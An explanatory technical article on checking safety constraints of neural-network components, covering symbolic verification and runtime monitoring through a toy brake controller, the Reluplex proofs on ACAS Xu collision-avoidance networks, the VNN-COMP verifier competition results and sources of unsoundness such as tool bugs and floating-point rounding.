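# Static Symbolic Verification and Runtime Verification of Safety Constraints on Learned Components

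## Checking a safety constraint before use and during use

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. Engineers use such components in cars, aircraft and software agents, where a wrong output can injure someone or cause costly damage. Developers cannot read a trained network line by line as they would a program, so they need other grounds for trusting it. One approach is to write a safety constraint, a condition that the component or the system around it must never violate, precisely enough for a computer to check.

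Engineers can check a safety constraint before the component goes into service or while it is in use. *Symbolic verification* takes place before use. It encodes the component and the constraint as mathematical formulas or sets, so that one computation covers infinitely many inputs and either proves the constraint for all of them or finds an input that violates it. *Symbolic test generation*, also done before use, applies many of the same techniques, but only to produce test cases. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, computes inputs that lead to a chosen behaviour. *Runtime verification* takes place during use. A program called a monitor follows the actual execution and checks only that execution against the constraint. People often confuse these activities, partly because all of them may start from the same written constraint.

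Many of the networks that symbolic methods handle are ReLU networks. Such a network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The output is usually a plain weighted sum of the last layer. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a function N, and a safety constraint on it often takes this form:

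for every x in P, N(x) lies in Q

Here P is a set of inputs and Q is the set of acceptable outputs.

### A brake controller with two neurons

An invented controller, far smaller than any real one, is enough to show how the methods differ. It takes the gap d to the obstacle ahead and the closing speed v, both scaled to convenient units, and outputs a braking command b:

b = 2·ReLU(v − d) − 3·ReLU(d − 0.2)

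The speed neuron, ReLU(v − d), increases the braking when the closing speed v is greater than the gap d. The gap neuron, ReLU(d − 0.2), reduces the braking when the gap is wider than 0.2. The constraint is that b must be at least 0.5 whenever 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.3 and 0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1. So P is the rectangle of inputs within those ranges, and Q is the set of outputs with b ≥ 0.5.

A tester would try some points. At d = 0.1 and v = 0.8, the controller outputs 1.4 and passes, and it also passes at most other points in the rectangle. The violations fill a small triangle with corners at (d, v) = (0.22, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7), which covers about 5.3% of the rectangle (an area of 0.008 out of 0.15). Ten tests drawn uniformly at random would all miss the triangle with probability 0.947^10, or about 58%. Fifty-five tests would reduce that probability to below 5%, but a tester who does not know the triangle's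 size cannot calculate how many tests are needed.

Symbolic verification reasons about the rectangle as a whole. Inside P the difference v − d is never less than 0.2, so the speed neuron is always active and contributes 2(v − d). The gap neuron may be active or not, and the verifier splits on it:

- If d ≤ 0.2, the gap neuron outputs zero and b = 2(v − d). This is smallest at d = 0.2, v = 0.5, where it equals 0.6. The constraint holds on this whole part of P.
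- If d > 0.2, then b = 2(v − d) − 3(d − 0.2) = 2v − 5d + 0.6. This is smallest at d = 0.3, v = 0.5, where it equals 0.1. The constraint fails.

The constraint fails at the point d = 0.3, v = 0.5, and the developers can keep this counterexample as a test case for every later version. Because the two cases together cover P, and the minimum of a linear expression over such a region lies at a corner, the procedure is *sound* (it never declares a constraint proved when some input can violate it) and *complete* (given enough time, it always reaches an answer). It can take a long time, however, because each neuron whose state the verifier cannot settle in advance doubles the number of possible cases, so n such neurons can give 2ⁿ cases. In *Safe AI*, a survey of how engineers might make AI systems acceptably safe, Rueß and Burton (2022) report that the constraint-solving methods typically do not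 scale to real-world networks with millions of neurons, and that approximations are faster but less precise.

The counterexample also helps with the repair. It shows that deleting the gap neuron would not be enough, because the term 2(v − d) is only 0.4 at that point. Adding 0.4 to the output would be enough, because it raises the minimum over P from 0.1 to exactly 0.5. But the repaired controller would also brake at 0.4 when d = 0.2 and v = 0, even though the car is not closing on anything. Rueß and Burton, whose running example is an automated emergency brake, point out that wrongful braking can cause severe harm. The proof would still be valid, but it would cover only the written constraint, which sets no upper limit on braking.

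In symbolic test generation, a tester might instead use a solver to find one input to the same controller on which the gap neuron is active and the car is closing fast, say d > 0.2 and v ≥ 0.9. The solver might return d = 0.25 and v = 0.9, for which the controller outputs 1.15 and passes. This tests the behaviour once but doesn't show whether the controller passes on the other inputs in the branch. The tester could also give the solver the violation, 2v − 5d + 0.6 < 0.5 with d and v in the rectangle, and would then get a counterexample, as the verifier did.

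The two activities differ when the search finds no violating input. If a complete solver has covered all of P, then no such input exists. A search that covered only selected branches, or ran out of time, does not prove this. Rueß and Burton similarly remark that searches guided by gradient descent or evolutionary algorithms may find failures efficiently but, when they find none, usually give no explicit level of confidence that none exist.

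### Where the case split comes from

The case split is a technique from ordinary software. *SELECT* (Boyer, Elspas and Levitt, 1975) presented an experimental debugging system meant as a compromise between automated program proving and the ad hoc debugging of the day. In *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, King (1976) described EFFIGY, a system under development at IBM since early 1973, and placed it between testing and proof. Testing leaves a program's behavior on untested inputs in doubt, while proof requires a precise specification and a formal argument, and in 1976 was far from ready for routine use.

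EFFIGY ran a program on symbols instead of numbers. Suppose the variable X holds the symbol a, the only assumption so far is a > 0, and the program reaches the statement "if X > 5". Both outcomes are possible, so the execution forks. One copy assumes a > 5 and the other assumes 0 < a ≤ 5. King called the assumptions accumulated along a path the *path condition*. It describes exactly the inputs that make the program follow that path, and King showed that every completed path has at least one such input. Solving a path condition therefore yields a test case. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that the technique was originally meant to test whether software can violate certain properties. According to Gurfinkel's course slides, *Symbolic Execution* (2020), symbolic execution boomed in the 2000s, when constraint solvers became readily available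 and made the classic algorithms practical.

A ReLU is equivalent to an "if" statement that returns z if z > 0 and 0 otherwise. The split on the gap neuron is thus a fork in King's sense, and "d > 0.2, with d and v in the rectangle" is the path condition of the failing branch. Loops give most programs an infinite tree of paths, which is why King conceded that the method was "still basically a testing methodology". A feed-forward ReLU network has no loops, so its tree is finite, though it may be enormous. If the network is of manageable size, the method can therefore check every path, which amounts to a proof, rather than only a sample of them as in most programs.

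King's account assumed integers of unlimited size and ignored overflow in the machine's registers. Rueß and Burton raise a similar weakness in network verification. A verifier works on a model of the network, perhaps with exact rational numbers, while the deployed version computes in floating point, so the deployed version can have a defect that the model lacks. The margin of 0.1 in the safe half of the brake example would absorb ordinary rounding, but the repaired controller has no margin because its minimum is exactly 0.5.

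### Watching one execution

Runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, were among the early contributors, with a tool that checked Java programs by analysing single executions. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives the standard definition of the field as the study of techniques for checking whether an execution of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The paper contrasts this with model checking, an older method that checks whether all possible executions of a system model are permitted. A monitor checks only one execution, which for most logics is a far easier computation, and it can check a black-box system for which no model exists.

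The monitor receives the execution as a *trace*, the sequence of states, inputs and outputs that one run produces. An online monitor processes the trace as it grows, and an offline monitor processes a recording afterwards. For the brake controller, an online monitor reads d, v and b at every step and compares b with 0.5 if d and v lie in the rectangle. When the car reaches d = 0.28 and v = 0.6, the controller outputs 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40 and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs neither the controller's weights nor a solver. But if the car never enters the triangle, even over a year, the monitor raises no alarm, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show whether the constraint holds for inputs that did not occur.

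This makes monitoring closely related to testing, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge. Both are usually incomplete, and a test oracle, the program that decides whether a test passed, is in effect a monitor. Unlike testing, runtime verification does not try to supply inputs that exercise the system thoroughly, but relies on the inputs the system receives in use.

The alarm's usefulness depends on where the monitor is placed. A monitor between the controller and the brakes can switch to a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as braking at a fixed 0.5 or more, before the weak command takes effect. One that only reads the log after the drive can report that the car braked too weakly, but it can't intervene.

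### Satisfied, violated, not yet decided

Most constraints on a running system concern time, and engineers often write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The best known is linear temporal logic, or LTL. The brake constraint becomes "always: if d and v are in the rectangle, then b ≥ 0.5". LTL judges infinite traces, because a reactive system has no natural last step, whereas a monitor only ever has a finite beginning. Bauer and colleagues bridge the difference with three verdicts:

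- *violated*, if no continuation of the trace so far could satisfy the property;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation would satisfy it;
- *not yet decided* (they write "inconclusive"), in all other cases.

A single step is enough to violate an "always" constraint permanently. Every possible continuation after the step with d = 0.28, v = 0.6 and b = 0.40 still contains that step, so later good behaviour cannot change the verdict. The monitor can never confirm that the constraint holds, however long the car has driven without a violation, because a violating continuation always exists. The next step might bring d = 0.3, v = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example. The verdict therefore stays at "not yet decided" even for a flawless controller, and the monitor for this constraint has only two states, undecided and violated.

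<br>

A finite trace can confirm some other kinds of property. "Eventually a good state is reached" is confirmed by the first good state, though no finite trace can refute it. Bauer and colleagues give an example from C++ programming, "no thread starts until initialisation has finished", which a finite trace can either confirm or refute. It is violated if a thread starts before initialisation finishes, and permanently satisfied if initialisation finishes first. A brake constraint limited to the next hundred steps could likewise be confirmed at step one hundred.

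In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) make this theory more rigorous and check every proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They call a finite trace *definitive* for a property when all its infinite continuations have the property. They interpret the question mark that a monitor outputs as a placeholder for a missing verdict, not a third truth value. They also show that the three-valued logic and ordinary LTL correspond exactly, so engineers don't have to learn a language with a different meaning to write constraints for a monitor.

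Building such monitors takes modest resources in practice. In the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but when Bauer and colleagues tried a collection of commonly used specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions. A more serious complaint is that monitors return the undecided verdict too often. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) calls the dominance of this verdict the main disadvantage of the three-valued approach for many interesting formulas, and grades some undecided cases as presumably true or presumably false.

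A monitor can confirm some "always" constraints if it draws on analysis done in advance. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a system that idles for a while and then emits either an error or a harmless signal r, after which no error can occur. A monitor built with a model of that system can return "satisfied" for "no error ever occurs" as soon as r appears, because the model rules out later errors that the trace alone could not. A completed proof for the brake controller would likewise rule out violations. The half-proof already rules out some, so a monitor that relies on it need only compare b with 0.5 when d is above 0.2.

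### Measuring how narrowly a constraint holds

A yes-or-no check of a safety constraint does not show how close a signal came to violating it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals under the rule that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one only barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas define the *robustness* of a signal, informally, as the largest disturbance it can tolerate before the truth value of the formula expressing the rule changes.

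Computing that distance exactly can be hard, so tools estimate it by following the structure of the formula. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, give the rules for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. The score of a basic condition such as x ≥ 0 is the value of x. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller score and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over time (strictly, the infimum) and "eventually" the highest (the supremum). A positive score means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it violates it, and zero is inconclusive. If a trace has a positive score r, every trace whose signals stay less than r away from it also satisfies the formula. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of sample points and, like other monitoring, needs no model of the system.

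For the brake constraint, the rules treat "if A then B" as "not A, or B". At d = 0.28 and v = 0.6, the output condition b ≥ 0.5 scores 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The condition of lying in the rectangle scores the distance to its nearest edge, which is 0.02, because d is that close to 0.3. "Not in the rectangle" therefore scores −0.02, and the whole implication takes the larger of −0.02 and −0.10. A short drive towards an obstacle might look like this:

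| Step | d | v | b | Score at this step | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.02 | not yet decided |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.02 | violated |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.06 | violated |

The recorded drive scores −0.02 overall, the lowest score of any step. The braking fell short by 0.10, but the score is close to zero only because the car was near the edge of the region where the constraint applies, so an engineer could easily misread it as a near miss. In step 1, just outside the region, the braking is even weaker, yet the score is positive. The score measures how far the trace is from a change of verdict. This is useful, but it measures danger only to the extent that the person who wrote the formula chose sensible boundaries. The score also depends on the units, since it compares gaps, speeds and braking commands on one scale.

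### A wrong gap reading

Every check so far assumes that d is the true gap. Suppose that the obstacle is at 0.15, the closing speed is 0.6 and a faulty sensor reports a gap of 0.35. The controller outputs 0.05 instead of the 0.9 it would output for the true gap, and the car hardly brakes. The monitor receives the same faulty reading, which lies outside the rectangle, so it raises no alarm. A proof would not have helped either, even for a repaired controller, because it relates the output to the number that enters the network and does not show that this number is correct.

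Bollig frames the general problem in terms of what an observer can infer. If a faulty execution and a healthy one produce identical observations, no monitor restricted to those observations can tell them apart. The remedy is to observe more, for example by adding a second sensor and a constraint that the two readings agree. Rueß and Burton make a related distinction between a component that is *faulty*, because it breaks its own specification, and a system that *fails*, because it acts unsafely. Their system-level goal for the emergency brake is that braking from any state in a set S of known safe states must lead to a state that is also in S. Checking b ≥ 0.5 contributes to that goal but does not establish it. The rest of the argument belongs in a safety case, the structured body of evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

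### Testing on the static side

In their survey of analysis methods, Rueß and Burton distinguish testing, symbolic verification and runtime verification, and class the first two as static. They list symbolic execution under testing, together with concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) explains that testing ensures a system meets its requirements only at selected points in its evolution, and that the results soon go out of date if the system keeps learning. On this view, testing is static because of when the evidence is produced, even though many people would call any method that runs the component dynamic. Ten random tests of the brake controller and a proof about its safe half both concern the weights as they were at the time of the check.

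Rueß and Burton claim that runtime verification, unlike the static methods, needs no adaptation to learned components. The brake example supports this. If the developers retrain the controller, they must repeat the case split on the new weights, but they can leave the monitor unchanged because it only reads three numbers and compares them with fixed limits. It would work equally well on a controller written by hand. For Rueß and Burton, the main difficulty is embedding monitors efficiently without disturbing what they observe, which is a problem in any physical system.

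The brake command is a favourable example, however, because its constraint can be written as a formula over quantities that the monitor can read from outside the network. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, nobody has a formula over pixels that specifies when a pedestrian is present. Rueß and Burton also mention a monitor that compares the pattern of active neurons on a new input with patterns recorded during training. This monitor depends on the network itself, so it is a harder test of their claim than the brake command is.

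## Collision avoidance networks: proving a constraint for every input

The brake controller has two neurons, so a person can split its cases on paper. The networks that drew many researchers into this kind of verification have 300 neurons each. They belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises a drone to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. The designers first computed the advice offline and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

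The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured in radians from the drone's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, also in radians;
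- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot show how a network behaves between the simulated points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore specified ten properties of the networks and tried to prove that each property holds for every input the property covers.

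### Two of the ten properties

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation the network must never advise "clear of conflict". Writing s for the scores, the property is:

for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

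Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a large vertical separation. If the intruder is behind the drone and flying in nearly the same direction, the network must either continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict":

for every input with 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds between 600 and 1200,
min{s(clear), s(weak left)} ≤ min{s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

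A verifier checks property 3 by searching for a violation, which is an input in the given range on which s(clear) is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions are four linear inequalities, and the property holds if no input in the range satisfies them all.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Everything in such a search is linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, is very good at deciding whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. It keeps the equations satisfied while adjusting the variables' values step by step until they are all within bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and no permitted adjustment can bring it back, there is no solution.

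Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") extends this to neurons. It represents each neuron by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then corrects each violating pair much as simplex corrects a violated bound.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output y is their sum. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? The search starts with every value at zero:

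| Step | x | Neuron 1 before, after | Neuron 2 before, after | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | y is not the sum of the neurons |
| Raise neuron 1, after | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | ReLU(0) is not 0.5 |
| Raise neuron 1, before | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | neuron 1 does not match x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | neuron 2 does not match −x |
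| Lower neuron 2, before | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The search finds a valid answer, x = 0.5, without having to split on whether a neuron is active. The case split used for the brake controller would have examined up to four combinations.

Repairing one pair can break another, so when Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits on that neuron and searches the active and inactive cases separately. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, and a neuron needs no split once the bounds show that its value before the ReLU is always positive or always negative. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the solver traces the contradiction to the split responsible, which may let it undo several later splits at once.

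Reluplex answered all eight simple queries, each in 93 seconds or less, with a limit of four hours per query. Gurobi, the best of the general-purpose solvers in the comparison, answered three, and two others answered none.

The ten properties took longer. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove property 3 for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours total. It needed about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ cases that 300 undecided neurons could in principle produce. For property 8, it found a counterexample after about 11 hours. The network disagreed with the original table there. Simulations had also revealed this discrepancy, and retraining was planned to correct it. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for a sufficiently distant intruder, took 50 hours on one network. Reluplex gave no answer for property 7 or for four of the 45 runs on property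 1.

A counterexample can expose a mistake in the written property rather than in the network, as happened with property 2. This property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may favour turning even when the intruder is far away.

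### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

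The proof turns any such puzzle into a ReLU network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and the clause "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

The value of each clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of the n clause values, so it reaches n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which no known algorithm can do.

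The inputs to a network can be fractions, however, so the construction must also force them to be 0 or 1. The appendix of *Reluplex* adds a part to the network for this purpose, but that part also allows x = 0.5. The theorem still holds with a small change to the construction. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes every value in between.

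NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no verification method is fast on every network, but some may still be fast on many useful ones.

### Bounding the output instead of searching for an input

Reluplex searches for a violation and proves the property if it finds none. Today's leading tools instead compute a bound on the output that holds for every input in the set. If the bound satisfies the constraint, this proves the property.

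The crudest way is to work with intervals. In the brake controller, v − d lies between 0.2 and 1, and d − 0.2 lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The speed neuron therefore contributes at least 2 × 0.2 and the gap neuron subtracts at most 3 × 0.1, so b is at least 0.1. This is the exact minimum because both neurons have their worst values at the same input, d = 0.3 and v = 0.5. In most networks, different neurons have their worst values at different inputs, so the intervals are too loose to prove the constraint.

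Another small network shows what the better methods do:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The constraint is y ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier doesn't know that.

1. *Intervals.* The first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y ≤ 1. This is not enough.
2. *Lines.* On this range ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line α(x − 0.5), whatever slope α between 0 and 1 the verifier chooses. Substituting both lines gives y ≤ (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α. With α = 0 this again allows y to reach 1. With α = 0.25 the x cancels and y ≤ 0.75.
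3. *Branching.* The limit is still above 0.6, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5), and α = 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5. The constraint holds in both halves.

The second step is *linear bound propagation*, in which the verifier replaces the neurons in each layer with such lines until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the inputs. Lines work better than intervals because they preserve the connection between neurons that depend on the same input. The third step is *branch and bound*, in which the verifier splits the problem only where a bound is too loose, then computes new bounds for each part.

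The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It chooses the slopes by gradient-based optimisation (the α in the name), and its bound computation incorporates the assumptions made at each split (the β). It can process many branches at once on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools combining bound propagation with branch and bound again performed best.

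### From days to seconds

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. For each *instance*, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for giving up, and it loses 150 points for an incorrect result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and the 2026 report lists thirteen.

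The 2026 competition included the original ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks and the others on one network each. This gave 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) decided all of them, finding that the property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. They typically needed a few seconds or less per instance. The 186 include five instances that Reluplex could not finish, one of property 7 and four of property 1.

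Faster hardware accounts for part of this, since all three tools used a graphics processor. But nnenum decided 183 instances without one, so better algorithms must account for much of it. The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

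α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track's 24 benchmarks, including all those on aircraft component life, taxiing controllers, safety certificates and text classifiers.

### Where the tools still fail

Many of the remaining instances concern *local robustness*, the property that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the larger or harder benchmarks.

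| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | one image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | two residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | two small models, about 70,000 parameters each | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | six convolutional networks trained to be robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
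| Traffic signs | three networks with binary weights or activations | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The share decided is 80% for CIFAR-100 and 63% for certified training. No tool proved a single traffic-sign instance.

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved every property it was given for a network of 138 million parameters, under limited changes to the pixels, but left many unresolved for transformers some 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, because a larger set leaves more neurons undecided. When Katz and colleagues tested robustness around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove it for changes of up to 0.01 in each input and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

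These percentages are also lower than they would be on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic method can verify. The certified-training benchmark deliberately includes instances on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds. Its proposer selected these from 60,000 test properties, only about 5% of which had timed out.

So engineers can now expect an answer for a small controller with a few inputs, and for some properties of much larger networks. Knowing what to conclude from a "proved" result is less straightforward.

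### When the verifier is wrong

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is no such test for a claimed proof. If a bug makes a verifier skip a branch, the verifier's output looks the same as it would after a genuine proof.

Such bugs are not rare. In 2026 the organisers recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate, a new tool, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and Agate's developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Even on ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks in the field, ACT received three penalties and nnenum one.

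The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, but that doesn't confirm its 77 extra proofs. The benchmark is also badly suited to exposing false proofs, because its proposers removed the images for which an attack finds a counterexample.

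SobolBox samples and optimises inputs without looking inside the network, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. Yet on ACAS Xu it declared 115 properties to hold and received no penalty, which shows that the scoring provides no way to distinguish such a search from a proof.

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual attacks. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 60 instances in this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed it, received one, its only penalty of the competition. Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions as ReLU networks, using the same idea as the proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple gave incorrect results on 14 of the 100 instances in that benchmark.

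Testing a verifier can still miss errors, though, as it can with any program. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier record its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the small network above, the record could consist of the split at x = 0 and the slope α = 0.5 for the right half. A checker would only have to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range, that each line lies on the correct side of its ReLU, and that the sums are right. Its result would not depend on the correctness of the search that found the split and slope. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Ladner and colleagues note growing research on such proofs and describe requiring them from competitors as a longer-term aim, so accepting the 2026 results still requires trusting the tools.

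Checkable proofs matter more now that AI coding agents can write most of a verifier. Claude Code, one such agent, wrote most of Vibecheck over two months, and Vibecheck came second overall with no recorded errors. If a verifier produced a checkable proof, users could trust its result regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proofs also have the weakness that Rueß and Burton raised. They apply to an ideal network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, and different processors or software versions may round differently.

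The verifier's own arithmetic has the same problem. Exact fractions would have slowed Reluplex by at least a factor of ten, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex exchanges and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that these measures increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

Until 2026 the competition handled rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraint only within a small tolerance. But a tolerance changes the question. One tool could correctly prove that an output never exceeds a limit while another returned an input that exceeded it only after the organisers had relaxed the limit, and both would count as right. Under the 2026 rule:

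- The input of a counterexample must satisfy the stated input limits exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and it refutes any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count against claimed proofs.

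Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run itself involves rounding, so cases very close to the limit could give different results on another machine.

Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stronger constraint than they need. The repaired brake controller had no margin for these errors. If its developers added 0.41 to the output instead of 0.4, the proof would have a margin of 0.01, which is enough if someone has shown that the rounding errors are smaller. Some verifiers also account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers claim this for runs on ordinary processors, but not for runs on graphics processors, which PyRAT needs for large networks.

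### From the network to the flight

Even a correct proof of property 3 shows only that the network will advise some turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Whether the turn avoids a collision depends on how fast the aircraft fly, how quickly the drone turns and what the networks advise over the following seconds. Monitoring property 3 in flight would have the same limitation, because the monitor would check the advice and not the distance between the aircraft.

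Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of networks and aircraft. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. A system that cannot avoid collisions under these conditions is unlikely to avoid them under real ones.

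Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before each run of the networks, so that the networks only ever receive finitely many different inputs.
2. Divide all possible collision states into small sets. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that leads from there to the collision. Discard the states where they would not.
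4. Repeat until no states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the latter case there is a complete path from a normal starting position to a collision.

A path found this way belongs to the system with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. If the replay produced no collision, they refined the grid and tried again.

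They usually had a collision in less than a minute, even on the first grid, and the original networks collided too. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the system causes the collision by turning the drone back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In a third case, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle θ passes from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range.

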